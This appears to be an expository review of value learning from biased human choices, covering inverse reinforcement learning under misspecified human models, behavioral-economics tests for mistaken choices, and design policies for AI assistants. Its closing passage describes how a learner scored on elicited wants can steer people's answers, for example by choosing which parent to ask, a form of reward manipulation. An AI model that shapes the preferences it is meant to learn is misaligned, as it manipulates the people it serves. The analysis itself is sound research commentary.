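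Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but Shah and colleagues were not enthusiastic, because the neural network was a poor planner. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, a learner with an exact planning method collected 98 percent of the reward, compared with about 87 percent for the networks. Exact planning also did better with each of the five biased demonstrators when they made no random errors. With some demonstrators who did make random errors, it collected as little as 9 percent. Better networks could narrow the gap, but the learner would still need the assumptions.

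Shah and colleagues admit that it is a strong assumption that people plan the same way across similar tasks. The lottery experiments give a reason to doubt it. In Bonn, people often violated stochastic dominance when the outcomes appeared in one format, but never when the same lotteries appeared in another.

### When the human model is wrong

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone will write a completely accurate model of human behaviour, except perhaps for very narrow tasks. So it matters how much damage a slightly inaccurate model does.

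Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who departed from perfect planning in eight ways, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. They then gave a learner either the correct human model or the noisy-choice model. For some systematically biased people, the learner with the noisy-choice model did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess.

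An approximate model of the bias was often good enough, though. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than those that assumed noisy choice. When the simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, it even helped to assume that they discounted the future too steeply, a different mechanism with similar effects.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a general guarantee. But they first proved that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, one can construct for any dataset a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. This person behaves unusually at precisely the actions the learner happened to see. Real people are unlikely to deviate in this way.

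Under stronger conditions, Hong and colleagues proved that the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The main condition is roughly that a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla as chocolate gets better. They found that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

Another test of the idea used a video game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft, often crashing because they misjudged gravity. The learner had to infer where each player was trying to land. The learner's error fell steadily as its human model moved from near-perfect play toward the way these people really played. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to find, and its best human model came from recordings of people whose goal the researchers already knew.

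Skalse and Abate's 2022 theorems are less reassuring. They show that a learner that assumes perfect choice has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that uses the noisy-choice model will still identify the best actions as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if the exact frequencies don't fit the formula. The woman who watches videos on seven nights out of ten fails this condition if going to bed is best for her. If the learner needs to rank all courses of action correctly, it can safely be wrong only about α.

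*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can lead a learner to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the real one. Small errors about how actions lead to outcomes can have the same effect.

In a made-up example, a man counts next year's rewards at 90 percent of their value. He is considering a project that takes 900 units of effort now and brings a benefit worth 1,010 next year. He values that benefit at 909 today, so the project gives him a gain of 9. The learner is given the effort and works out the gain from how often he chooses such projects, but it uses 92 percent instead of 90 and so infers a benefit of only 988. If an assistant later learns his true discount rate and combines it with the inferred benefit, it will calculate a loss of about 11 and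 advise him against a project he wants. With a smaller error in the discount rate, the effort and benefit would have to be larger for the advice to flip, but the theorem sets no limit on their size.

Hong and colleagues proved almost the opposite, that a small error in the discount rate leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. The two results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward function fits the data, while Skalse and Abate allowed any reward function, including ones with huge positive and negative rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate call Hong and colleagues' assumption unrealistic. They also object to measuring error by comparing the numbers in two reward functions, because the numbers can be close even when the functions rank everything in opposite orders. But they agree that their negative results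 may not hold if the learner can narrow down the possible rewards in advance, which was possible in the landing game but isn't for a person's whole set of values.

Their measure of error is also severe because it ignores how strongly the person cares. If someone is almost indifferent between two options, getting the order wrong counts as a complete failure. This partly explains another of their theorems, that tiny changes in observed behavior can produce very large errors. For example, if a woman picks tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time, a small error in the count may make her seem to prefer coffee, though getting coffee would hardly bother her.

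### How a bias can reveal what someone wants

Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight departures from perfect planning they studied made a person's wants easier to infer, at least at some strength, if the learner had a correct model of the person. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

A perfect chooser picks A every time, whether they like it slightly more than B or far more, so a learner can't tell how strong the preference is. A noisy chooser picks A 73 percent of the time if the preference is slight and 95 percent if it is strong, so the learner can infer its strength from how often they make mistakes.

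Systematic biases can help in the same way. In one of the simulations, a driver was stuck behind a slower car. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the other lane whether they cared a lot about speed or only a little, so the learner found out almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged if they didn't. Watching them removed about half of the learner's uncertainty. Beth's detour around the donut store is informative too, because someone with no weakness for donuts would have had no reason to take it.

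All of these people were simulated, and the advantage depends on the learner knowing their bias. A learner that doesn't know it could mistake someone who swerves off the road for a far-sighted driver who enjoys danger.

### What the 2026 results add

Recent papers define the problem more precisely but don't solve it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof about systems that learn from a long personal archive. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same kinds of records but call for different actions. In at least one of those worlds, the system will choose the right action no more than half the time, and a longer archive won't help. The system could tell the worlds apart using reliable statements from the person, an experiment, or a good reason to rule one world out.

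Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analysed a case in which a person repeatedly picks among several options, and an observer sees the picks but not whether they succeed. Suppose one website's advice works 40 percent of the time, and its user remembers half of the failures as successes. To this user, the advice seems to work 70 percent of the time. Someone with an accurate memory, using a website whose advice really does work 70 percent of the time, would return to it in the same pattern. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the picks can do no better than guess which of the two people is biased, however long they watch. An observer who also knew how often the advice worked would have more evidence for telling them apart.

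In one model of confirmation bias, people dismiss more failures the more confident they already are, which can keep them choosing a worse option forever. It is not known whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching, but an observer who can intervene could test for it by making the person's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will give up on the option, while a person with strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it. The proof that this works assumes the person is very confident in the option beforehand, and the test involves giving people bad results on purpose.

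The test doesn't work for every bias. Some people notice every failure but overlook a fixed share of successes, whatever they believed beforehand. A run of forced failures looks the same to them as to an unbiased person, so both react the same way and the observer can't tell them apart.

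## Which tests can show that a choice was a mistake?

Behavior alone can't separate a bias from a preference, so calling a choice a mistake requires other evidence. One kind is whether the person revises the choice, but that depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. Economists have looked for other tests because governments tax, ban and nudge on the assumption that some choices are mistakes. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tries out three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

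The tests check for "improvable" choices, a slightly broader category than mistakes. A choice is improvable if a planner with the same information, who knew the person's aims and could calculate perfectly, would choose differently. Someone who buys the third-cheapest printer because comparing twenty more would take all afternoon has made an improvable choice, but it may not be a mistake, since the afternoon could be worth more to them than the money they would have saved.

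### Misunderstandings, wrong aims and missed options

A person can choose badly because she misunderstands the options, pursues the wrong aim, or fails to find the option that best serves her aim. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove that a person's aim is wrong.

Suppose a health official says that people drink too much soda because they put too little weight on their health. The official could show that drinkers care about their health but don't think about it when they buy soda, that they underestimate the risk of disease, or that they don't realize how disease would affect their lives. Each of these is a misunderstanding of the consequences. If a drinker knows all the consequences and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, the official has no more facts to show her. Morlat's respondents were in much the same position in the guillotine example.

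It is easier to show that someone misunderstood the options than to show that she failed to find the best one, because a researcher can ask her what she thinks the options are. Someone who understands every option may still seriously consider only two of them, or settle for a rough guess at which she prefers.

### Checking what people understood

In the main experiment, 999 Americans chose between bags of colored tickets, knowing that the researchers would draw one ticket from the chosen bag. For example, one bag might pay a sure sum and the other a 50 percent chance of $30. The sure sum was always $1 more or $1 less than the lottery's average payout, so in this example it was $16 or $14. The higher and lower sums were about equally common, so someone who cared only about the average payout would take the sure sum about half the time.

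In other problems, the researchers divided both chances of winning by five, so that people chose between, for example, a 20 percent chance of $14 and a 10 percent chance of $30. These problems test for the common ratio effect, the tendency to choose the riskier option more often when every chance of winning shrinks in the same proportion.

Before each choice, two-thirds of the participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each color and the amount it would pay. They took the sure sum 74 percent of the time. When both options were risky, they chose the safer one 15 percentage points less often, a drop called the common ratio effect. If misreading the problem caused these patterns, they should have been weaker when people filled in the table correctly, but they were stronger. People took the sure sum in 75 percent of cases with a correct table and 67 percent of cases with an incorrect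 one. The common ratio effect was 15 points with a correct table and 8 points with an incorrect one.

To find out how many errors the tables could detect, Bernheim and colleagues gave the same people riskless choices between two bags of tickets. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but people had to calculate it from a formula, such as 0.5 × $30. One bag always paid more than the other, so each choice had a right answer. The table shows what happened in every 1,000 of these choices.

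| | Chose the larger sum | Chose the smaller sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Filled in the table correctly** | 745 | 27 |
| **Made an error in the table** | 149 | 79 |

The check missed 27 of the 106 wrong choices, about a quarter. It also flagged 149 right ones, about two-thirds of everything it flagged. This doesn't worry Bernheim and colleagues, because they think someone who misread the task and still picked the larger sum was just lucky, so a planner shouldn't rely on her choice. Luck can't fully explain these results, since guessing would have been right half the time and the people who misread the task were right 65 percent of the time. But the argument is a fair reason to leave such choices out of the evidence, which is a milder step than calling them mistakes.

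Some people wrote down both sums correctly and then chose the smaller one. They may have doubted their arithmetic. When one sum was already printed as a number and the other had to be calculated, they chose the printed one 68 percent of the time. When both had to be calculated, they showed no clear preference.

Lotteries are easier to misunderstand than fixed sums, so the tables probably miss more errors in lottery problems. In 6 percent of the cases where someone faced both versions of a lottery problem, they gambled when the sure sum was $1 above the lottery's average payout and refused when it was $1 below. The tables flagged only a quarter of these reversals, although some of these people may have been nearly indifferent between the gamble and the sure sum. So passing the check doesn't prove that caution over small sums is a real preference.

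### What people mean when they say they are unsure

A researcher could also ask people how confident they are in each choice and discard the choices they doubt. Psychologists have found that people are often more accurate when they are more confident in tasks such as judging which of two lights is brighter.

For lotteries, this test gave the strange result that gambling was the mistake. People rated their confidence below 50 out of 100 in about 11 percent of the lottery choices. They took the safe option in 43 percent of those choices and in 78 percent of the others. The common ratio effect was also reversed in the low-confidence choices. Discarding these choices would make people look more cautious than they were.

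People who have just picked a lottery may be unsure about their choice only because they don't know whether they will win. To check this, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new participants eight reasons why someone might lack confidence in a choice. The researchers illustrated each reason with an example about a man named Chris, who is choosing between two social events, and asked participants to rate how well each reason fitted their own choices.

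Four of the reasons suggest that the choice could have been better: the person didn't fully understand the options, may have misapplied her own criteria, hadn't thought about what she wanted, or had used an unreliable shortcut. The other four don't suggest this: she saw more than one right way to weigh the options, couldn't predict how the outcomes would feel, had chosen something risky, or liked both options about equally.

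In lottery tasks, people gave the top rating to a reason from the second group in 87 percent of choices and to one from the first group in 22 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 because people could give several reasons the same rating. The riskiness of the chosen option was the top reason in half of these choices. In the riskless tasks, people gave the top rating to reasons that suggest an error in 52 percent of choices, so a low rating means different things in different tasks.

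People may not know why they feel unsure, but the reasons they give fit their choices. When one option was a sure sum, the researchers estimate that riskiness was the main source of doubt for 50 percent of people who gambled and 26 percent of those who took the sure money. Wording the question more precisely helped only a little. When the researchers asked another 349 people how certain they were that they had made their best decision, given their preferences and what they knew, the top reason for doubt suggested an error in 38 percent of lottery choices.

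### Prospect theory without risk

The third test checks whether people show the same pattern in another task where it is plainly a mistake. If they do, it may be a mistake in the original task too. The best-known example is an experiment by Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*.

Oprea studied the patterns of choice described by prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People tend to pay more than $2.50 for a 10 percent chance of $25, but less than $22.50 for a 90 percent chance of it. The pattern reverses for losses. People also show loss aversion, turning down an even chance of winning or losing unless the possible gain is well above the possible loss. Economists usually attribute these patterns to people's attitudes toward probability and loss.

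Participants in the experiment valued sets of 100 boxes. One set had $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other 10. In the lottery version, Oprea would open one box at random and pay out its contents. In the "mirror" version, he would open all the boxes and pay out the average, so this set was worth exactly $22.50. The mirror version involved no risk, so participants' attitudes to risk couldn't justify valuing it at anything else.

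People made nearly the same errors with mirrors anyway. Among the 184 participants in the main experiment, the pattern of overvaluing small chances and undervaluing large ones was about 97 percent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14 percent showed them with lotteries but not mirrors.

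Oprea accepts that people behave as prospect theory describes, but concludes that much of this behavior comes from the effort of combining an option's many parts into one value. If the behavior is largely error, he argues, policymakers shouldn't treat it as a guide to what people want.

### The dispute over the mirrors

Some participants may have thought that the mirrors were lotteries. According to the research blog Data Colada, 75 percent got at least one comprehension question wrong before they started. The median participant among the other 25 percent valued mirrors at their true worth and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In Oprea's data, 21 percent of participants also gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments.

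Someone who has no idea what she is valuing can still show the pattern. If she picks a number between $0 and $25 at random, her answers will average $12.50, which is far too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too low for one worth $22.50. She will seem to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, even though she never considered the chances.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the median hides the pattern in people's errors. Even among people who got every comprehension question right, the average value given to the mirrors was wrong in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and about three-quarters of the individual errors went that way. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors was similar too. He also pointed out that the questions were meant to teach people the task, and that their answers improved as they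 went along.

This reply doesn't rule out random answers. A few of them can shift the average a lot without changing the median. Most would also err in the predicted direction, because most of the scale lies above $2.50 and most of it lies below $22.50. And people who answer carelessly about lotteries will probably also answer carelessly about mirrors, which would create a correlation. Follow-up experiments that used simple choices instead of stated values gave conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider that found almost no difference between lotteries and mirrors, and Data Colada cites one by George Wu that found large differences.

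Bernheim and colleagues looked at how people choose when they know that the riskless tasks involve no risk. In the table, a "safe" choice in a riskless task means choosing the bag that matches the sure sum in the lottery version. Someone who always took the larger amount would choose that bag half the time and show no common ratio effect.

| How people saw the tasks | Lotteries: took the sure sum | Lotteries: common ratio effect | Riskless: took the "safe" bag | Riskless: common ratio effect |
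|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table until after all the choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Filled in a table before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Red box reminding them there was no risk | 77% | 14 points | 56% | 8 points |
| Display like Oprea's, no reminder | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| Display like Oprea's, with a reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |

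The first row looks like Oprea's result, since people behaved much the same with and without risk. In the other rows, the habits are strong with lotteries but weak or absent in the riskless tasks. The tables that people filled in show why. Those who described a riskless bag as a gamble took the "safe" bag 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the rest. Many people had apparently applied their ordinary caution to something they thought was risky.

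Oprea suggested that people who fail comprehension questions are less attentive and use the same shortcuts in every task. If so, attentive people should be less cautious with real lotteries too. In the experiment with a display like Oprea's, people who answered every question correctly took the sure sum slightly more often than the others (81 percent compared with 75), but showed no such preference in the riskless tasks.

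Complexity still caused many errors. Even with the reminder, people chose the smaller amount in 27 percent of the riskless tasks that used Oprea's kind of display, but these errors didn't look much like caution. Bernheim and colleagues studied only gains, so they didn't directly test Oprea's findings about loss aversion.

### When the difference is only noise

Random answers are neither a preference nor a bias, because a bias is systematic. But they can look like a bias, as they do when a confused person values Oprea's boxes. Noise can also make people seem biased when researchers measure the same preference in two ways.

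For decades, experimenters have found that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Infante and colleagues cited this kind of mismatch, and many psychologists think it shows that people have no stable preference. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) consider whether people instead have stable preferences but express them with more noise under one method than the other.

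Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers a 50 percent chance of $30 to a sure $14. When they choose between the two, they are careless and take the $14 in 45 percent of cases. When they state what the lottery is worth to them, they take more care, and only 10 percent name a sum below $14. Their preferences are the same under both methods, and most answers favor the lottery under both. But an experimenter who compares the 45 percent with the 10 percent will wrongly conclude that people are more averse to risk when they choose than when they set a price.

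O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and another 424 from two recent papers. In roughly 70 to 80 percent of them, people looked more cautious when choosing. But 80 to 90 percent of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences once the researchers allowed for noise and differences between people.

The test is easy to pass, because even under the researchers' strictest assumptions, half of all possible results would count as consistent with stable preferences. The two recent papers included choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stricter test. In that test, the researchers rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 datasets. The stricter test assumes that both preferences and noise follow a bell curve, so some of the rejections may occur only because that assumption is wrong.

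Noise therefore probably doesn't explain all of the differences, but the remaining ones had no consistent direction. People were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in about half of the sets, and less cautious in the rest. An analyst who adjusted everyone's choices for excess caution would have made many of the measurements worse.

### Discarding suspect choices

When a test gives good reason to distrust some of a person's choices, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose setting those choices aside and relying on the rest, even if the rest still conflict. Their rule is that option A is better than option B for a person if she never chooses B when A is available. If she sometimes chooses each, the rule leaves them unranked.

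Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and picks A when all three are on offer. The rule ranks A above B because she never chooses B when she could have A, and it ranks B above C because she never chooses C when she could have B. It doesn't rank A and C, because she has chosen each when the other was available. This removes the circle without anyone having to decide which of her choices was wrong. Bernheim and Rangel prove that under weak assumptions their rule never produces a circle.

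These tests don't rely on the assumption that the person has a hidden, consistent ranking, so they avoid much of what Infante and colleagues object to in preference purification. Infante and colleagues think choices deserve respect because the person made them, whether or not the choices reveal anything deeper.

Tests for mistaken choices need to separate the options from the circumstances of choosing. A car's color is part of the option because it stays the same if somebody else chooses for the buyer. The hour of the choice, the default and the wording are circumstances. If each set of circumstances created a new option, no two choices could conflict, and a planner couldn't use any of them to decide what to do in a new situation.

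The rule often gives no answer. One example is the woman who plans in the afternoon to go to bed early but watches videos at night. Some people would discard the nighttime choice as a lapse of self-control. Others would discard the afternoon plan, because she feels how enjoyable the videos are only at night. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her choices can't show which one to discard, and that an analyst who keeps both has to leave the two options unranked. The savings client's two answers leave her plan unranked in the same way, unless there is a reason to discard one answer, such as evidence that she misread a description.

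### Learning from people whom the frame doesn't move

Wording or a default can change some people's choices while others choose the same thing either way. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) uses the people whose choices stay the same to estimate what people want. The method works even when each person chooses only once, so nobody can see directly whose choice would have changed.

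Their example is a company that wants permission to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40 percent give permission. When they have to opt out, 65 percent do. If the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and nobody goes against a default just for the sake of it, there are three kinds of customer:

| Share of customers | Must opt in | Must opt out |
|---|---|---|
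| 40% | Give permission | Give permission |
| 35% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 25% | Refuse | Give permission |

The 40 percent who took the trouble to opt in would also have shared their data if sharing had been the default. Likewise, the 35 percent who opted out would have refused if not sharing had been the default. These two groups make up 75 percent of customers, and 53 percent of them (40 out of 75) prefer to share their data. The remaining 25 percent go along with whatever the default is.

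Extending the 53 percent to all customers requires assuming that whether people follow the default is unrelated to what they want. Goldin and Reck warn that this will often be false. Suppose customers who dislike sharing their data feel strongly about it, while most of those who would rather share don't much care. The first group will overcome the default, and many of the second will follow it. If 80 percent of the followers would rather share, the figure for all customers is 60 percent. Without any assumption about the followers, the figure could be anywhere from 40 to 65 percent, so the company can't tell whether a majority would rather share.

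Researchers can narrow this range if they know more about people. They can compare followers with consistent choosers who have the same age, income and other characteristics. They can also make some people more susceptible to the default without changing what they want, for example by having them memorize a ten-digit number before they choose. Goldin and Reck applied their approach to workplace pensions with different enrollment defaults. A sizable majority of the consistent employees wanted to enroll, but susceptibility to the default was strongly related to that preference, so extrapolating from them to the followers would have been unsafe. Employees likely to leave the firm within two years were especially likely to prefer not to enroll.

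The method also assumes that a consistent choice is a good one. An employee might turn down the pension under both defaults because she gives too much weight to this month's pay. The method would count her as a consistent chooser who doesn't want a pension, and her error would become part of the estimate for everyone else. The method can remove the effect of a frame the researchers vary, but it can't detect a bias that affects people the same way under every frame.

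### Is a false alarm worse than a missed mistake?

Bernheim and colleagues think that a test does more harm by flagging sound choices as mistakes than by missing real mistakes. One reason is that researchers can combine tests, so a second test may catch a mistake that the first one misses, but a sound choice that the first test removes is lost as evidence. The other reason is that governments may use the results to overrule people, which requires strong proof in a liberal society.

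False alarms do even more harm when they fall mostly on one kind of person. The confidence test mainly flagged people who gambled, so a planner who trusted it might take away options that risk-takers wanted and believe they would be grateful.

The argument is weaker when a missed mistake would be severe and permanent and a false alarm does little harm. Suppose a bank delays unusual transfers of $20,000 by a day so that it can call the customer, and one in 50 of these transfers would go to a swindler. The other 49 delays are false alarms, but if the call always exposes the fraud, each delay prevents an average loss of $400. Most customers would probably accept a day's wait for that. They would feel differently if the bank canceled all 50 transfers, because some of the other 49 customers might need the money to buy a house.

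## How should a value learner treat biased choices?

A value learner makes many small decisions on a person's behalf, often when the person isn't available to ask, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will treat choices that look biased. They have five main policies to choose from. The table applies each one to the savings client, who refused a plan and then accepted it when it was worded differently.

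| Policy | What the savings assistant does |
|---|---|
| Copy observed choices | Enrolls her if the offer is worded like the one she accepted |
| Follow stated wishes | Enrolls her if she has said that she wants to save more |
| Impose standard axioms | Treats both descriptions as one plan and picks a single answer for her |
| Show the conflict and ask | Puts the descriptions side by side and does what she then says |
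| Predict what she would endorse | Works out what she would say after careful thought and acts on that |

### Copying choices and following instructions

The best argument for learning from people's choices is that people act on many wants they have never put into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI agent learns more from what people choose or from what they write.

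In the researchers' online experiment, 267 American adults each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. While they could still look back at those choices, they wrote instructions for an agent that would face similar problems on their behalf. For each person, the researchers set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from late 2025, and gave one the 13 choices and the other the instructions. The person then made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many each agent predicted correctly. A bonus depended on a randomly drawn decision, made by either the person or an agent, which gave people a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

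| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

An agent with no information about the person was right 65 percent of the time. The choices raised that by nine percentage points, and the instructions raised it by six. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they didn't come from the easiest problems.

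People's instructions seem to have left out things that mattered. They averaged 239 characters, while the AI's instructions averaged 1,546 and worked about as well as the choices. The gap between the agent with people's instructions and the agent with their choices was also larger for people who often showed Allais-type patterns. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none in the first round, but each additional pattern lowered the score of the agent with instructions by about 4.1 points and the score of the agent with choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more of these patterns care about more features of a lottery and find it harder to describe how they weigh them.

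People may not be able to judge which kind of information to provide. Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents, and 56 percent picked the better one, excluding people for whom the agents tied. That is too close to half to distinguish from guessing.

All of these scores measure agreement with later choices that nobody had asked people to reconsider. Suppose a woman shows the Allais pattern in both rounds but would drop it if she saw Savage's ticket table. An agent that copies her pattern gets a perfect score, while one that makes the choice she would have switched to scores lower, even though she might have been grateful for it. The scores are a reasonable measure of how well people communicate their habits of choice to a machine, but they can't show that copying those habits serves people better. Ellis and Huang also warn that a person's true preferences may be unclear, for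 example when she has present bias.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, consider this the main failure of copying. A record of choices mixes a person's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. A recommendation system that learns from such records can keep people scrolling and count that as success.

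Few researchers defend copying as an account of what people value, but many rely on something close to it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about training AI on human feedback, so their sample probably leans toward preference-based methods. Those methods may be good enough for some tasks. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize using preferences as a general target but accept it for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they want to trade price against quality.

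Following stated wishes works best when someone's actions fall short of her plans. If a woman says she wants to be in bed by eleven, her assistant learns of a goal it could not have inferred from watching her stay up late for a month. But people leave out conditions that seem obvious to them. Ellis and Huang's example is a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Edelman and colleagues add that after a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell which wishes the user would have voiced unprompted and which were suggestions she accepted.

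Developers often apply this policy when they guide language models with written principles and instructions, but models differ in how much weight they give those instructions. Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the choices and the instructions, then examined problems where the two favored different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of these conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. Two assistants with the same information about a person may therefore make different decisions for her when her instructions conflict with her choices.

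### Making the choices consistent

An assistant could instead assume that any violation of the standard axioms is an error and replace the person's choices with a consistent set. The usual defense of the axioms is that people who break them can be exploited, as in what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He owns A, and a trader offers to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a small fee each time. He prefers what he gets in each swap, so he accepts all three and ends up with A again, having paid three fees.

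The exploitation argument is easiest to make against circular preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how Gustafsson (2022) tried to extend it to all of expected utility theory. He first argued that a person who can't rank some pair of options is also exploitable, then used the assumption that people can rank everything to defend the other axioms, including independence. Thornley (2023) replied that a person with gaps in her ranking can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If Thornley is right, Gustafsson's argument for independence loses its first step. Independence could still be correct for other reasons. The argument from Savage's ticket table, for instance, doesn't depend on anyone being exploited.

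Filling the gaps can also do harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system that has to rank every career or every way of organizing society would steadily push people who had not yet formed a preference toward whatever it ranked highest. An assistant would also have to pick which of two conflicting choices to change, since the axioms seldom determine which.

Imposing the axioms makes most sense when someone must act and can't ask the person affected, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient who left inconsistent answers about risk. It is also fairly safe when hardly anyone would defend the original choice. If a client has picked the more expensive of two otherwise identical electricity contracts, she is unlikely to object when an assistant switches her to the cheaper one.

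### When asking is worth the trouble

Asking people provides information that their choices alone can't, and it leaves the decision with them. Several recent proposals do this. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to lead each user through a reflective conversation, on the grounds that people in unfamiliar situations often form their preferences through reflection.

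Edelman and colleagues favor a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a hard decision, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive. It doesn't ask which reply they prefer, because people may then split into camps or offer slogans.

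Edelman and colleagues also discuss when a change of values counts as an improvement. A new value might repair an error or omission in the old one, or it might help someone decide when each of two conflicting values should take priority. Someone torn between honesty and tact could settle on respect for the listener and use it to judge when to be blunt. A similar check would help with revised choices. A client who can name what she overlooked has given better evidence of a mistake than one who only clicks "change my answer". Edelman and colleagues admit that the wider approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

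Questions take time, and people who are asked too many stop thinking about their answers. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows when a question is worth asking.

Let q be the probability that a person's choice is a mistake. Suppose the loss is 3 if the system corrects a choice she meant, and 1 if it leaves a mistake alone. Leaving the choice alone then has an expected loss of q, and correcting it has an expected loss of 3 × (1 − q). Correcting has the lower expected loss only when q is greater than 0.75.

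Now suppose the system can ask, that the question costs 0.4 in time and annoyance, and that the answer is always right.

| Chance of a mistake (q) | Leave it | Correct it | Ask first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.4 | Leave it |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Ask first |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Correct it |

Asking is the best policy when q is between 0.4 and about 0.87. At 0.3 the choice is probably fine, and the burden of asking outweighs the expected benefit of preventing a mistake. At 0.7 asking is worth the burden. If the system couldn't ask, it should leave the choice alone at 0.7, even though the choice is probably a mistake, because wrongly correcting a good choice does much more damage than leaving a mistake uncorrected.

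Designers rarely know q well enough to be sure which row of the table applies. For the irrelevant alternatives axiom, the average correction rate was 71 percent in the laboratory and 21 percent online. Correction rates are only a rough guide to how many choices were mistakes, but a designer who relied on the laboratory rate would ask, while one who relied on the online rate would not.

Answers aren't always right either. The next table shows how much a question saves, before subtracting its cost, if people answer less reliably.

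| How people answer | Saving at q = 0.3 | Saving at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it was a mistake | 0 | 0.38 |
| They call 80% of their mistakes "mistakes", but also 60% of the choices they meant | 0 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, a question with a penalty of 0.4 is no longer quite worth asking at 0.7. At 0.3 it is worthless, because the system would leave the person's choice alone whatever she said. Even if she said "that was a mistake", the probability would rise only to 0.63, which is below the 0.75 threshold.

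Ignoring someone who has just asked for a change is a poor way to help her. The problem comes from setting the penalty for a wrong correction at 3. Much of the harm in a wrong correction comes from overruling the person, and a system that makes a change at her request hasn't overruled her. Designers should therefore set a lower penalty for changes that people ask for, as long as the question didn't suggest the change to them.

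### How a question can steer the answer

A leading question could produce the last row of that table, where most people say they made a mistake whether or not they did, so their answers are almost useless. This effect may be unintentional. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology to argue that asking people what they want influences what they come to want.

The danger grows when a system is also scored on how well it satisfies the wants it discovers, because it then scores higher if people turn out to want something easy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask one parent and treat the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child expects a reward of 10 from pursuing that goal and only 1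 from pursuing medicine. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother, and so choose its own goal while appearing to learn it from a parent.
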